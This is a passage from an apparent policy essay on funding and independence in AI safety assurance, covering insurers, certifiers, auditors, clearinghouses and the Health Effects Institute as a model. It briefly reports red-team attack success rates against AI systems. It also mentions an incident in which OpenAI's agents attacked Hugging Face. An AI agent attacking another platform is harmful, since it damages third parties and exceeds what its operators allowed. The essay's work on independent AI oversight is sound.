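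Kvist's comparison of AI agents with cars explains what AIUC is trying to build. "It’s not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it’s independent bodies", he told Fortune (2025). Carmakers do some of the testing, though, and IIHS bases some ratings on their data after verifying it.

AIUC's founders argue in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host has invested in AIUC, that standards, audits and insurance each need the other two. An insurer needs a standard to tell careful AI developers from careless ones, and without audits developers would grade themselves against it. Insurance gives developers a reason to comply, because compliance can lower their premiums. It also gives the insurer a reason to get the standard right, because nobody will buy the insurance if the requirements are too onerous, and the insurer will pay for the accidents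 if they are too lax. Dattani says that insurers in earlier industries funded both the standards and the auditors, and expects the same arrangement to pay for research on AI.

The founders also argue that testing can make up for the shortage of data on AI accidents. Auditors deliberately attack a system, record how often and how badly it fails, and pass the results to insurers, who already know how to estimate the cost of a data leak or a lawsuit. Kvist reports that some attacks succeed up to 25% of the time in the first round, and that this rate often falls by 90% after the developer adds safeguards. The host objected that attackers adapt, and cited research in which human testers eventually broke every defence they tried. AIUC responds to this problem by repeating the tests every quarter with new attacks. This helps, but only real losses can show whether the test results predict accidents.

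Developers pay AIUC for certification, typically five or six figures a year, so the host asked why it would not fail as the credit rating agencies had. Kvist answered that Moody's "does not have financial skin in the game outside of trust". AIUC planned to arrange policies on behalf of established insurers, which would hold the risk, and to tie its own pay to their profit on those policies. Large losses would then cut AIUC's income and might drive the insurers away. This gives AIUC an incentive to be accurate, though a weaker one than if it paid the claims itself, and it would collect certification fees either way. Kvist also said that the market, including what customers will pay for, ultimately decides how much testing is enough.

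### Who should hire the assessor

Weil argues for more than this in an essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI. The essay responds to proposals for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that a state approves to check AI developers. Under most of these proposals, the developer chooses and pays its verifier, and Weil expects developers to shop for a lenient one. He writes that "competition yields accuracy only when there is a cost to being wrong".

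He would instead require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurer assess them. The insurer could employ its own specialists or hire an outside firm that reported to it. It would lose money on claims if it underestimated the risk, and lose the customer to a rival if it overestimated it. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, but would not have to judge AI models itself.

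Under AIUC's model, the developer decides whether to seek a certificate and pays for it. Weil's argument implies that attaching insurance to the certificate is not enough if the developer can still drop a strict assessor. Weil and Dattani agree, however, that California's SB 813 was wrong to offer developers protection from liability in return for certification.

Kvist and Weil also read UL's history differently. Kvist sees the UL mark as evidence that insurers can create a lasting standard. Weil notes that manufacturers now pay for UL's testing, and thinks this still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn, so they want strict tests. An AI system can harm people who never bought it, for example through a cyberattack on another company, and its customers may not pay much to prevent that. If Weil is right, UL's present success is a poor reason to trust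 AI certifiers who depend on developers' fees.

The AIUC founders have since proposed a mutual insurer, a type of insurer that its policyholders own. Under the plan in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026), leading AI companies would put their money at risk together, and the mutual would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Each company would have reason to watch the others, since it would help to pay for their accidents. But they would all save money if the mutual never studied precautions that would be expensive to adopt.

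### What the view has to show

This view holds in AI only if a missed hazard costs the funder more than a lenient test earns it, and if that loss comes soon enough to affect what the funder studies. Car insurers have frequent crashes to learn from, but many insurers are avoiding AI risk altogether, which leaves them little reason to study it. CSIS cites a report that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

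The funder must also publish what it learns. An insurer that understands AI risk better than its rivals can set better prices, but it loses that advantage if it shares its research. IIHS does not have this problem, because it sells no insurance and its ratings can influence car buyers only if they are published. Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, which might help, but disclosing an assessment of one developer is different from publishing research into better tests.

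The best examples here rely on insurers' money, so the case for funding by certifiers needs separate evidence. The most persuasive example would be a certifier that paid for research, learned that its own profitable test missed serious hazards, published the finding, and changed the test at a cost to itself. IIHS did something close to this with the small-overlap test, but it did not depend on fees from the car makers whose ratings fell.

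## The case for public or pooled money instead

A certifier that finds a serious fault in its own test may lose the income from selling it. Critics of provider-funded research conclude that somebody else should pay for the science. They base their case largely on research into financial auditors, who check the accounts of the companies that pay them. They don't assume that anyone at a certifier is dishonest.

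### Bias without bad faith

Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997) that even an entirely honest auditor cannot stay impartial towards a client who hires, pays and can dismiss them. They think the auditor's judgment is usually biased while interpreting the evidence, without the auditor noticing, which psychologists call self-serving bias. Codes of ethics and the threat of punishment ought to work against the problem people usually imagine, in which an auditor reaches an unbiased judgment and is then tempted to misreport it.

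Their main evidence is a series of experiments about a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. All participants read the same case file, each in the role of plaintiff or defendant. They predicted what an impartial judge had awarded and then tried to negotiate a settlement, with a substantial penalty if they failed. Plaintiffs predicted much higher awards than defendants did, and the size of the gap strongly predicted whether a pair would settle. Participants had nothing to gain from a slanted prediction, because the judge had already ruled and the other side never saw the prediction.

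The researchers then tried to remove the bias. They paid participants for accurate predictions and had them write essays arguing the other side's case, but neither had a measurable effect. After the researchers explained the bias in detail and tested whether participants had understood it, participants expected their opponents to be biased, but not themselves. When participants learned their role only after reading the file, the bias shrank substantially and almost every pair settled quickly.

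The timing result suggests a reason to separate scientists from certifiers' money. A scientist who knows from the start that a certifier is paying for a study of its own test is like a participant who reads the file already knowing they will be the plaintiff. A scientist paid from a common pool, with no stake in any particular test, is more like a participant who reads the file before learning their role. This is only an analogy, since nobody in these experiments designed a study or held a grant.

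In a study described in Accounting Today's *Paper's findings not new to profession*, auditors who imagined that the client had hired them were 30% more likely to find that its accounts complied with accounting rules. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that people's private judgments favoured the party they were affiliated with, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgments matched their public statements, which suggests that they believed what they said.

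In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) describe how an auditor's small concessions might grow into serious ones, a process they call moral seduction. One year the auditor lets a borderline accounting practice pass. The next year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was wrong. By the fourth year the auditor may be helping to hide the problem. They offer this as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

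They also explain why investigators rarely find proof. In 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission held hearings on whether consulting work compromised auditors. The commissioners looked for an email or memo showing deliberate corruption, and the industry's lobbyists replied that nobody could point to a single tainted audit. But if the bias is unconscious, nobody will have written such a memo. For the same reason, the lack of known distortion in research funded by UL or Lloyd's Register Foundation is only weak evidence that there was none.

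A theory that predicts no visible evidence in any single case is hard to refute, so it has to be tested by comparing many cases. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons disagree on whether consulting fees bias audits, and that there is only indirect evidence that clients' power to hire and fire auditors makes audits worse. The accounting scholar Mark Nelson argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before reforming it. *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (Bazerman, Moore and colleagues, 2006) replied that doing nothing carried the greater risk.

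A university scientist also has less of a financial stake in the results than an auditor, because a grant is usually paid whatever the results are. The bias is probably stronger among the provider's own staff, who choose the topics and decide whose grant to renew. They may sincerely believe that their company's test is the most promising one to study.

In a statement to the SEC, *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Loewenstein told it to forget about "better training or stronger sanctions" and eliminate auditors' conflicts of interest. For research, this would mean finding another source of money.

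### What a certifier gains from the standard

As with the two coffee pot tests, money would affect the choice of studies even if everyone judged the evidence perfectly. Suppose a $1 million study of a certifier's own test would raise the chance that a standards committee adopts the test from 50% to 70%. If adoption is worth $10 million to the certifier, the study brings an expected gain of $2 million, twice its cost. An equally good study of a competitor's test would cost the same but reduce the certifier's expected income, so a sensible manager would pay only for the first. These figures are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever adoption is valuable enough.

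Assurance providers also gain from rules that require more checking. Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, reports that American accounting firms are trying to protect more than $400 million in fees that they could lose if the SEC relaxes audit rules introduced after Enron. The rules may be worth their cost to investors, but the firms that collect the fees are poorly placed to judge.

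The market for AI assurance is also growing this way. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Avani Desai runs Schellman, the audit firm that works with AIUC. The headline of her article, *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), announces a "giant loophole" in the agreement, and a note discloses that Schellman sells the services under discussion. An auditor writing in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) wants rules that would stop careless competitors from undercutting careful ones. Both auditors know the trade and may well be right, but their advice would also tend to bring their firms more business.

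In 2000 Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, sent the head of the SEC a letter arguing that Andersen should remain free to sell Enron both audits and consulting. According to Moore and colleagues, Andersen's lead audit partner at Enron had written it. A regulator reading the letter would have thought the argument came from a satisfied customer.

### The clearinghouse

Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein listed several possible reforms, including having an outside body appoint auditors or set their fees. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists policy memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, combines these ideas. It proposes that Congress create a federal body between AI developers and their auditors.

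It would work as follows:

1. Developers that opt in pay a fee to the clearinghouse, which uses the money to support a market of independent auditors.
2. Audit firms apply for accreditation. They have to meet minimum benchmarks and standards, and the government oversees them directly.
3. When a developer needs an audit, the clearinghouse assigns it one of the accredited firms.

The assignment step matters most for the client-pays conflict. According to research that Moore and colleagues review, clients become more likely to change auditors after a critical report, so an auditor has a reason to avoid writing one. Under the clearinghouse, the developer would not choose the auditor, so an auditor would not lose its next job by writing a critical report.

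The fee is the weaker part of the plan. If developers can opt out, they can leave and stop paying when the assigned auditors are too strict. The clearinghouse would then have a reason to keep developers as a group satisfied, even though no individual auditor would. A compulsory fee would solve this problem but would probably be harder to get through Congress.

Assigning auditors would not correct a weak test, because every assigned auditor would use it. The accreditation standards would therefore need good science behind them, and the audit firms should not pay for it. The clearinghouse could spend some of its fees on research that compares test methods. A certifier could still do excellent research of its own, but the people setting the standard would have other research to compare it with.

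DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that a draft bill in the US House of Representatives would require large developers to hire independent verification organisations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, would license these organisations. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the draft would also give CAISI $100 million a year, partly to continue setting standards. The bill could therefore reduce conflicts of interest in standards work by paying for much of it with public money, but it would leave in place the conflict that arises when developers hire their own verifiers.

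### A pooled fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, Tech Policy Press, 2025) proposes a common fund financed by leading AI companies, without government money. Each company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels of the time, this came to between $10 million and $50 million per company, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to what a large American company pays for its financial audit. Contributions would rise with the companies' spending.

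The fund would select and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. The non-profit would decide who qualified as an assessor and which evaluation methods to approve. Assessors would rotate after a set period so that none became too attached to one company. They would also have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face penalties.

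Pooling removes a company's power to reward a particular assessor, but not the interests that all the contributors share. Every developer would save money if the approved methods were cheap and easy to pass. Certifiers in a pool might disagree about whose test to study, which would be healthy, but they would all gain from research showing that AI needs more certification. A fund that drew on developers, certifiers, insurers and charities would at least include people with reasons to object to each other's favourite methods.

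### Public money for measurement

Governments can also pay for the science directly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has launched a programme to evaluate AI models on blind test data, which developers have not seen and so cannot prepare their models for, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The institute does not sell certificates, so it would lose no income if a popular commercial test turned out to be weak.

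The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre that could compete with industry for staff while staying independent of commercial interests. Its work would include research on measuring AI models and developing the methods that underpin international standards. In some places, certifiers now pay for this work.

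Existing public grants are modest. The UL institutes, for example, get very little of their money from the federal government. But the certifiers' documented spending on AI safety is not large either. CAISI's proposed $100 million for a single year is more than UL committed to its centre at Northwestern, or than the two York programmes cost over about a decade. That money would also have to cover other work, but a government that wanted to replace the certifiers' funding could afford to.

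The experience certifiers gain from seeing products fail would be harder to replace. They could supply data and comments without choosing the studies, but they might share less if they had no part in the research.

### Who else has a stake

Defenders of provider funding can reply that the alternatives also have conflicts of interest. In AI, much of the money that does not come from certifiers comes from developers, their employees or their investors.

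The largest AI companies already have a pooled research fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from charitable donors such as the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund is partly meant to enable standardised outside evaluations of advanced AI, so developers are helping to pay for research on how others should test their models.

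An outside non-profit, the Meridian Institute, originally ran the fund, and Koivula and Tlaie cite that arrangement as a precedent for their own plan. But Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. The donors' own association now administers grants for research that could embarrass the donors. This may not have changed anything in practice, but it shows that a pooled fund's independence can depend on one small organisation staying open.

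Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. These were all unrestricted charitable donations. Transluce received nothing directly from the companies, holds no shares in them and had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy in November 2026.

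These are real protections. An employee who donates privately has less power over Transluce than a company that can cancel a contract. Transluce also refuses money that would give a funder editorial control. It bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems, and its policy follows AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators. Still, donors connected to two of the companies it might evaluate provided 38% of its income. The share that comes from AI wealth may be higher, because under its policy Transluce counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave. A donation from someone who had left Anthropic the month before would not appear in the 32%.

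METR, another non-profit evaluator, has said it takes no funding from the leading AI laboratories. But when it investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR spent the credits on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack.

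Whether the credits count as funding depends on the definition. METR could not use them to pay salaries, but without them it would have had to pay OpenAI for the use of its models or do without the models. A bill of $400,000 could discourage any small non-profit from investigating. But a company that supplies such an expensive resource can make some investigations much easier than others. Under its policy, Transluce may accept credits as a non-monetary resource but must disclose them, which seems a reasonable minimum.

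Personal ties are harder to express as a percentage. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials also point out that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at a leading laboratory are well suited to evaluating its models. Both points have some merit, but similar points could be made about certifiers, who also know the subject because they work in it.

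In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman tries to map all these ties at once. He traced the connections of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that had called for companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. On his map, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help create evaluation organisations, and staff move among all three. Many of the charities belong to the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good and has long funded work on AI risk.

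One of his examples has ties to the certification industry. Rajiv Dattani, co-founder of the certifier AIUC, sits on the board of METR, a non-profit whose independence is supposed to distinguish it from commercial auditors. Dattani was previously METR's chief operating officer and was also a founding adviser to Transluce.

Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with oil companies instead of AI companies. He expects the reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that he is criticising the structure, not anybody's intentions, and that the public has to be able to trust the structure. His test, borrowed from METR's own policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew about a conflict would trust the assessment materially less.

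The map shows that the ties exist, but not how strong they are or what effect they have. A small field would have many connections even if nobody influenced anybody. The comparison with oil is also imperfect, since many of these donors give because they think AI is dangerous. Some might prefer research that makes AI look more dangerous, while a donor with shares in an AI company could profit from a reassuring result. Critics disagree about which influence to worry about. Curi reports that White House officials and AI executives see some evaluators as too close to the companies, while others attack the same evaluators for their links to effective altruism.

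Certifiers still have a conflict of interest, but a charity that replaces one may have an interest in the company being tested rather than in selling a particular test. The best funder for research on test methods would be one that gained from neither the company's success nor the test's sales, and a government comes closest.

### Political pressure on public funds

Governments have other interests, and politicians can limit a public funder's independence. When the SEC proposed strict limits on auditors' consulting work in 2000, the accounting industry persuaded 46 members of Congress to write or call with objections. According to Moore and colleagues, some threatened to withdraw the SEC's funding. The largest accounting firms and their trade association gave more than $38 million to political causes between 1989 and 2001. The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, gave way and later called that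 decision the biggest mistake of his time there. Certifiers or AI developers could put similar pressure on a public laboratory whose findings threatened their income.

Public rules can also change with the government. After Enron, Congress created a board to oversee auditors. That board has proposed withdrawing some quality-control standards it adopted in 2024, as Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports. One of those standards requires the largest auditors to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls.

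The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence. Partly for this reason, its clearinghouse plan would have the government oversee private auditors instead of doing the audits itself. But the same agencies would accredit the auditors and assign their work, and political pressure could still influence those decisions. An administration that distrusted effective altruism, for example, might refuse to accredit evaluators with links to it, however good their methods were.

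Concern about this exists on both sides of politics. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* recommends that Congress raise CAISI's funding and protect its mission "against political turnover". Long-term funding would help. Moore and colleagues suggested appointing an audit firm for a fixed term, perhaps five years, during which the client could not dismiss it. Congress could fund a research laboratory on similar terms. A public laboratory that had to ask for money every year could be more exposed to pressure from its funder than UL's non-profits, which have large investments to fall back on.

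## The case for taking the money under strict rules

Governments, charities and AI developers all have interests in the results of safety research, just as certifiers do. A third view therefore gives less weight to where the money comes from than to who chooses the questions, picks the scientists, judges the finished work and decides whether to publish it. If the funder makes none of these decisions, it has few ways to influence the result.

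Under strict rules, a certifier would pay for research and scientists could learn from its experience of failed products, but it would not control what they studied or reported. The best-documented example of this arrangement is an American research institute that studies the health effects of vehicle exhaust and is partly funded by car makers.

### The Health Effects Institute

In 1978 and 1979, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and car company chief executives looked for a better way to produce science they could trust, according to slides from the Health Effects Institute. They launched the institute as a non-profit in 1980. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) records that by 1986 the EPA and 24 makers of cars and engines shared the institute's costs, and that Congress had asked the GAO, its audit office, to examine the institute's controls and credibility.

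According to the Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025), the sponsors approve the board's members, who may not be affiliated with any sponsor. The board appoints the scientific committees, and the sponsors have no say in those appointments.

A research committee writes the calls for proposals. Outside experts score the applications, the committee chooses among the best, and the board gives final approval. If a study involves human subjects or is likely to influence regulation, outside auditors check it midway.

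The finished report goes to a separate review committee. This matters because scientists who chose a study and supervised it for several years may be reluctant to find that it failed. The review committee collects comments from outside experts, asks for revisions, and writes a critique that the institute publishes with the report. The institute publishes all results, welcome or not, along with the underlying data where confidentiality allows, and it never recommends policies.

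Sponsors keep some influence over the agenda. They give the institute a lot of advice on its five-year research plans, then use those plans to decide whether to renew their funding. The institute's committees have the final say on priorities, so a sponsor cannot veto a study, but it can stop funding the institute. Committees that want the institute to survive presumably take this into account.

### Two disputed studies of air pollution

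The hardest test of the institute's rules was a dispute over fine particles, which come largely from burning fuel. The Harvard Six Cities Study (1993) followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that mortality was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. An American Cancer Society study (1995) of 552,138 adults found a 17% difference across 50 cities.

In 1997 the EPA used both studies to support new limits on fine particles. Industry, members of Congress and some scientists questioned the results. Critics suggested that smoking or lack of exercise might explain some of the deaths, and that a few years of pollution measurements could not represent decades of exposure. Some demanded the original data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality.

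Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked the Health Effects Institute to organise an independent reanalysis, and gave it access to the data. The institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes how it kept the work independent of both sides. The institute's board appointed nine scientists to oversee the work. It ruled out anyone who had been affiliated with the two studies, but did not automatically exclude people with public opinions on the new limits. Two of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published criticisms of the evidence.

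Thirteen teams applied to do the reanalysis. After narrowing them down on merit, the panel looked for three kinds of conflict: research meant to advance a position on the limits, close ties to the original researchers, and authorship of the EPA's review of the science. It chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The original researchers supplied their data and answered questions but did none of the new analysis. They could publish comments on it in a separate part of the report.

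The team first checked a sample of the original records and repeated the calculations. It found a relative risk of 1.28, meaning 28% higher mortality, for the Six Cities study, which had originally reported 1.26. For the American Cancer Society study, it found 1.18, compared with the original 1.17.

The team then tested whether other reasonable methods would make the association disappear. Adding marital status, physical activity and lung function changed little. But the association weakened when the team accounted for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, or for similarities between neighbouring cities. In the Six Cities data it also fell substantially when the team allowed for the decline in pollution over the years, though it remained statistically significant. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible, and the reviewers added that no single study could establish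 the cause.

At the time, vehicle and engine makers typically supplied half of the institute's money and the EPA supplied the other half. The reanalysis upheld evidence for limits that industry had challenged, but the institute also published weaknesses in the evidence behind the EPA's rule. This suggests that the institute favoured neither sponsor.

The argument continued after the reanalysis. In 2009, the Health Effects Institute published an extended analysis of the American Cancer Society data. According to DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009), it confirmed the risks and suggested that deaths from heart disease might be much more common than previously thought. A year later, Arnett (2010), in *The EPA's Fine Particulate Matter PM2.5 Standards, Lung Disease and Mortality*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy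 group, called the association weak and claimed that the standards cost at least $70 billion a year with no benefit to public health. Good rules can help people check whether scientists analysed their data properly, but people may still disagree about whether a regulation is worth its cost.

### What certifiers could copy

The institute's two main sponsors, car makers and the EPA, had conflicting interests. Car makers would save money if exhaust turned out to be less harmful, while the EPA had a rule to defend, so each had a reason to check that the institute wasn't favouring the other. Certifiers and AI developers who shared a fund might not have such conflicting interests, unless insurers or large buyers of AI systems also paid into it.

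The reanalysis also began with a question that everybody already considered important, so it is better evidence that sponsors did not control the answer than that they do not influence which questions are studied. The institute's recent work provides a little evidence on the second point. According to its annual report for 2025, one study found that national exhaust rules had probably reduced harmful birth outcomes. Its energy programme, whose sponsors include ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips and Halliburton according to HEI Energy's *Sponsors*, found that oil and gas activity was the main source of air pollution around study sites in Texas, New Mexico and Colorado. Another study, more convenient for the industry, suggested that Colorado's required 2,000 feet between wells and homes helps to limit harmful exposure. Companies therefore paid for research on some questions with unwelcome answers,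 but these examples come from the institute's own account of its work, and a list of completed studies cannot show which studies were never proposed.

### A smaller public contribution

Public money for the institute has fallen. The EPA awarded it $25 million for 2015–2020 and the same amount for 2020–2025. The current grant is $15 million for the five years to August 2030, according to HigherGov, a commercial database of government awards.

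The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* describes its funding from the EPA and the vehicle industry as typically balanced, but does not give the amount each sponsor pays. If the industry had matched the EPA's earlier grants and kept paying at the same rate, its share of the combined funding would rise from 50% to 62.5%. The industry could also cut its payments to restore the balance, which would leave the institute with less to spend. The annual report lists 19 vehicle and engine makers as sponsors, down from 28 in 2000, although mergers may explain part of the fall. The institute is looking for more sponsors.

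Equal funding is harder to maintain than a rule about who sits on a committee, because if one side cuts its contribution, the institute must either shrink or depend more on the other. An AI research fund would face the same choice if a government promised to match the certifiers' money and later withdrew.

### When a foundation owns the certifier

A certification business can instead be owned by a charitable foundation, as Lloyd's Register is, or controlled by a non-profit shareholder, as UL Solutions is. The main benefit is that the foundation or non-profit can spend its share of the profits on research that will never earn a return.

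Ordinary shareholders would want the company to pay for research only if it increased their returns. In the coffee pot example, they would have little reason to support a study of test B, which earned less than test A. A foundation has no shareholders of its own, so it could pay for the study out of its dividends, publish the result for everyone to use, and regard the money as well spent.

The foundation's income still depends on the certificates. If its study persuaded the standards committee to adopt B while certification remained voluntary, the certifier's income would fall and the foundation would have less to spend on research. Trustees could foresee this loss even if no rule forbade the study.

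The charitable purpose may even make the conflict harder to notice. A manager who protects profits for shareholders knows whose interest that serves, but a trustee who protects them to pay for fire research can sincerely believe that safety comes first. If Bazerman and his colleagues are right about self-serving bias, the good cause gives the trustee another honest-sounding reason to prefer test A.

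A foundation can weaken this link by selling shares in the certifier and investing the proceeds elsewhere, as UL's non-profits have begun to do. It can also fix its research budget for several years, so that a fall in certification income does not immediately reduce its grants. Neither step determines who chooses the studies, so the foundation could also give its money to a body like the Health Effects Institute, with a board that the certifier does not control and separate committees for choosing and reviewing research.

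### Proposed rules for AI auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) contains the most detailed rules of this kind for AI. It proposes that outside auditors with access to confidential information examine the most advanced AI companies. The auditors could be commercial firms or non-profits, but they would have to be independent.

An auditor's pay could not depend on its findings. No single client could provide a material share of an audit firm's revenue. In other industries the usual limit is 10% or 15% of annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher one, because there are few leading developers to audit. Firms would keep their audits strictly separate from consulting. People moving between an auditor and a developer would have to wait out a cooling-off period.

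Many AI experts own shares in the companies that need auditing, so banning all of them from audits could leave too few auditors. The proposed compromise would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and require other team members to disclose theirs. Someone who had recently left a developer could do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it. Public registers would list auditors' affiliations and financial interests, and anyone departing from the normal rules would have to explain why.

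Brundage and colleagues do not think disclosure is enough. As long as developers choose and pay their auditors, they see a serious risk that audits will turn into "rubber stamping". They suggest payment by insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy as alternatives, but do not recommend a particular one because there is little evidence on how well these work. They wanted to see progress on this by the end of 2026.

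Most of these rules address the conflict that arises when clients pay their own auditors. The proposals cover research funded by certification providers in less detail. Philanthropists, governments and leading AI companies would pay for research into better audit methods, and auditors would help develop the criteria they apply. AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would fund public assessments of audit quality. One suggested measure is whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This would help identify careless auditors, but it would not reveal that a test they all used was weak.

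The proposals also include an oversight body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. To prevent capture by AI developers or the auditing industry, many of its board members would come from outside both. Its money would come from several sources. If it also commissioned research on test methods, it would resemble the Health Effects Institute.

### The paper's own authors

*Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, and three of them work for companies that sell AI certification. Rajiv Dattani and Cristian Trout are at AIUC, and Ryan Tovcimak is at UL Solutions. Other authors work for non-profits that evaluate AI models, including METR, Transluce and Apollo Research. More auditing would mean more work for many of these organisations.

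The title page gives every author's employer. A note explains that each author contributed writing, research or review to at least one section, and that only Miles Brundage, the corresponding author, necessarily endorses the whole paper. Authorship also does not imply an employer's endorsement. These disclosures are useful, but the note does not identify who worked on which section, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the AIUC authors helped with the insurance passages. It also does not mention funding, although AIUC is one of the funders of AVERI, Brundage's own institute.

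The question matters because the paper describes insurers as "natural principals for auditing services", and AIUC, which combines insurance with certification, could gain if policy makers agreed. Gabriel Weil, another co-author, has made a similar argument about insurers on his own, and a company's ability to profit from the argument does not make it wrong. The paper also warns about capture by the auditing industry, which a simple sales document would be unlikely to do.

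A proposal about auditing would probably be worse without input from people who do audits. In the air pollution reanalysis, experts with a stake in the result contributed without deciding the conclusions. Industry representatives advised on the plan, and the original researchers wrote signed comments. Certifiers could contribute to research on AI tests in the same way, with their advice on record and someone else responsible for the conclusions.

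### Whether rules can make captured research look clean

The main objection to this view is that good rules can give credibility to research that a funder has already steered. The coffee pot certifier could pay for its studies of test A through an institute with an independent board and two committees of excellent scientists. Every rule might work, and there would still be no good study of test B. A standards committee might also trust the evidence for A more than if it had come directly from the certifier.

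Disclosure does not solve this problem either. A statement that the funder had no role in a study's design, analysis or publication can be true even if the funder influenced which study was done.

The rules would have to start before anyone writes a grant proposal. The certifier should pay into a general fund for research on product safety, and an independent committee should decide what to study. The rules could require the committee to compare any test it examines with the most promising alternative, even if that alternative would cost the sponsor money. The committee could also publish the topics its sponsors suggested and the ones it turned down, so outsiders could see whether the sponsors usually got what they wanted.

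Open data adds a further protection, because critics can repeat an analysis they distrust. The air pollution studies held up when they were reanalysed, and a poor study might not have. But nobody can reanalyse a study of test B that never took place. Reanalysis also requires somebody with the money and motive to demand it. Car makers and the EPA could both afford a long dispute over fine particles, but the people whom a weak AI test would harm may not know that the test exists.

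## Whether a sponsor's money changes what research finds

Independent committees and public lists of rejected topics cost money and slow research, so they are worth having only if sponsors' influence is large enough to matter. Researchers usually measure that influence by collecting many studies of one kind of product and comparing those the seller paid for with the rest. The comparison can show that the results differ but not why, because nobody assigns sponsors to studies at random. A company may pay mainly for studies of products that already look promising, or choose scientists who use different methods.

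Most of these comparisons concern drugs. A publisher of employment tests is a closer parallel to an assurance provider, because it sells a test and also produces research on whether that test works.

### Publishers of integrity tests

Employers give job applicants integrity tests to predict who will steal, stay away from work or perform badly. Researchers judge such a test by its validity, the correlation between applicants' scores and their later behaviour. A validity of 0 means the test predicts nothing, and 1 means it predicts perfectly.

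*The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) combined 104 studies. For job performance, it found an average validity of .27 in studies written by test publishers and .12 in studies by anyone else. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993), which drew on 665 estimates, had found a validity of .41 for supervisors' ratings of performance.

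These correlations are easier to judge as numbers of people. The last column below assumes that test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve.

| Source of the estimate | Validity | Above-average workers among 100 applicants with above-average scores |
|---|---|---|
| A test that predicts nothing | 0 | 50 |
| Studies by non-publishers | .12 | 54 |
| Studies by publishers | .27 | 59 |
| The 1993 analysis | .41 | 63 |

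An employer who relied on the publishers' studies would expect more than twice the benefit that the other studies support, though both estimates are modest.

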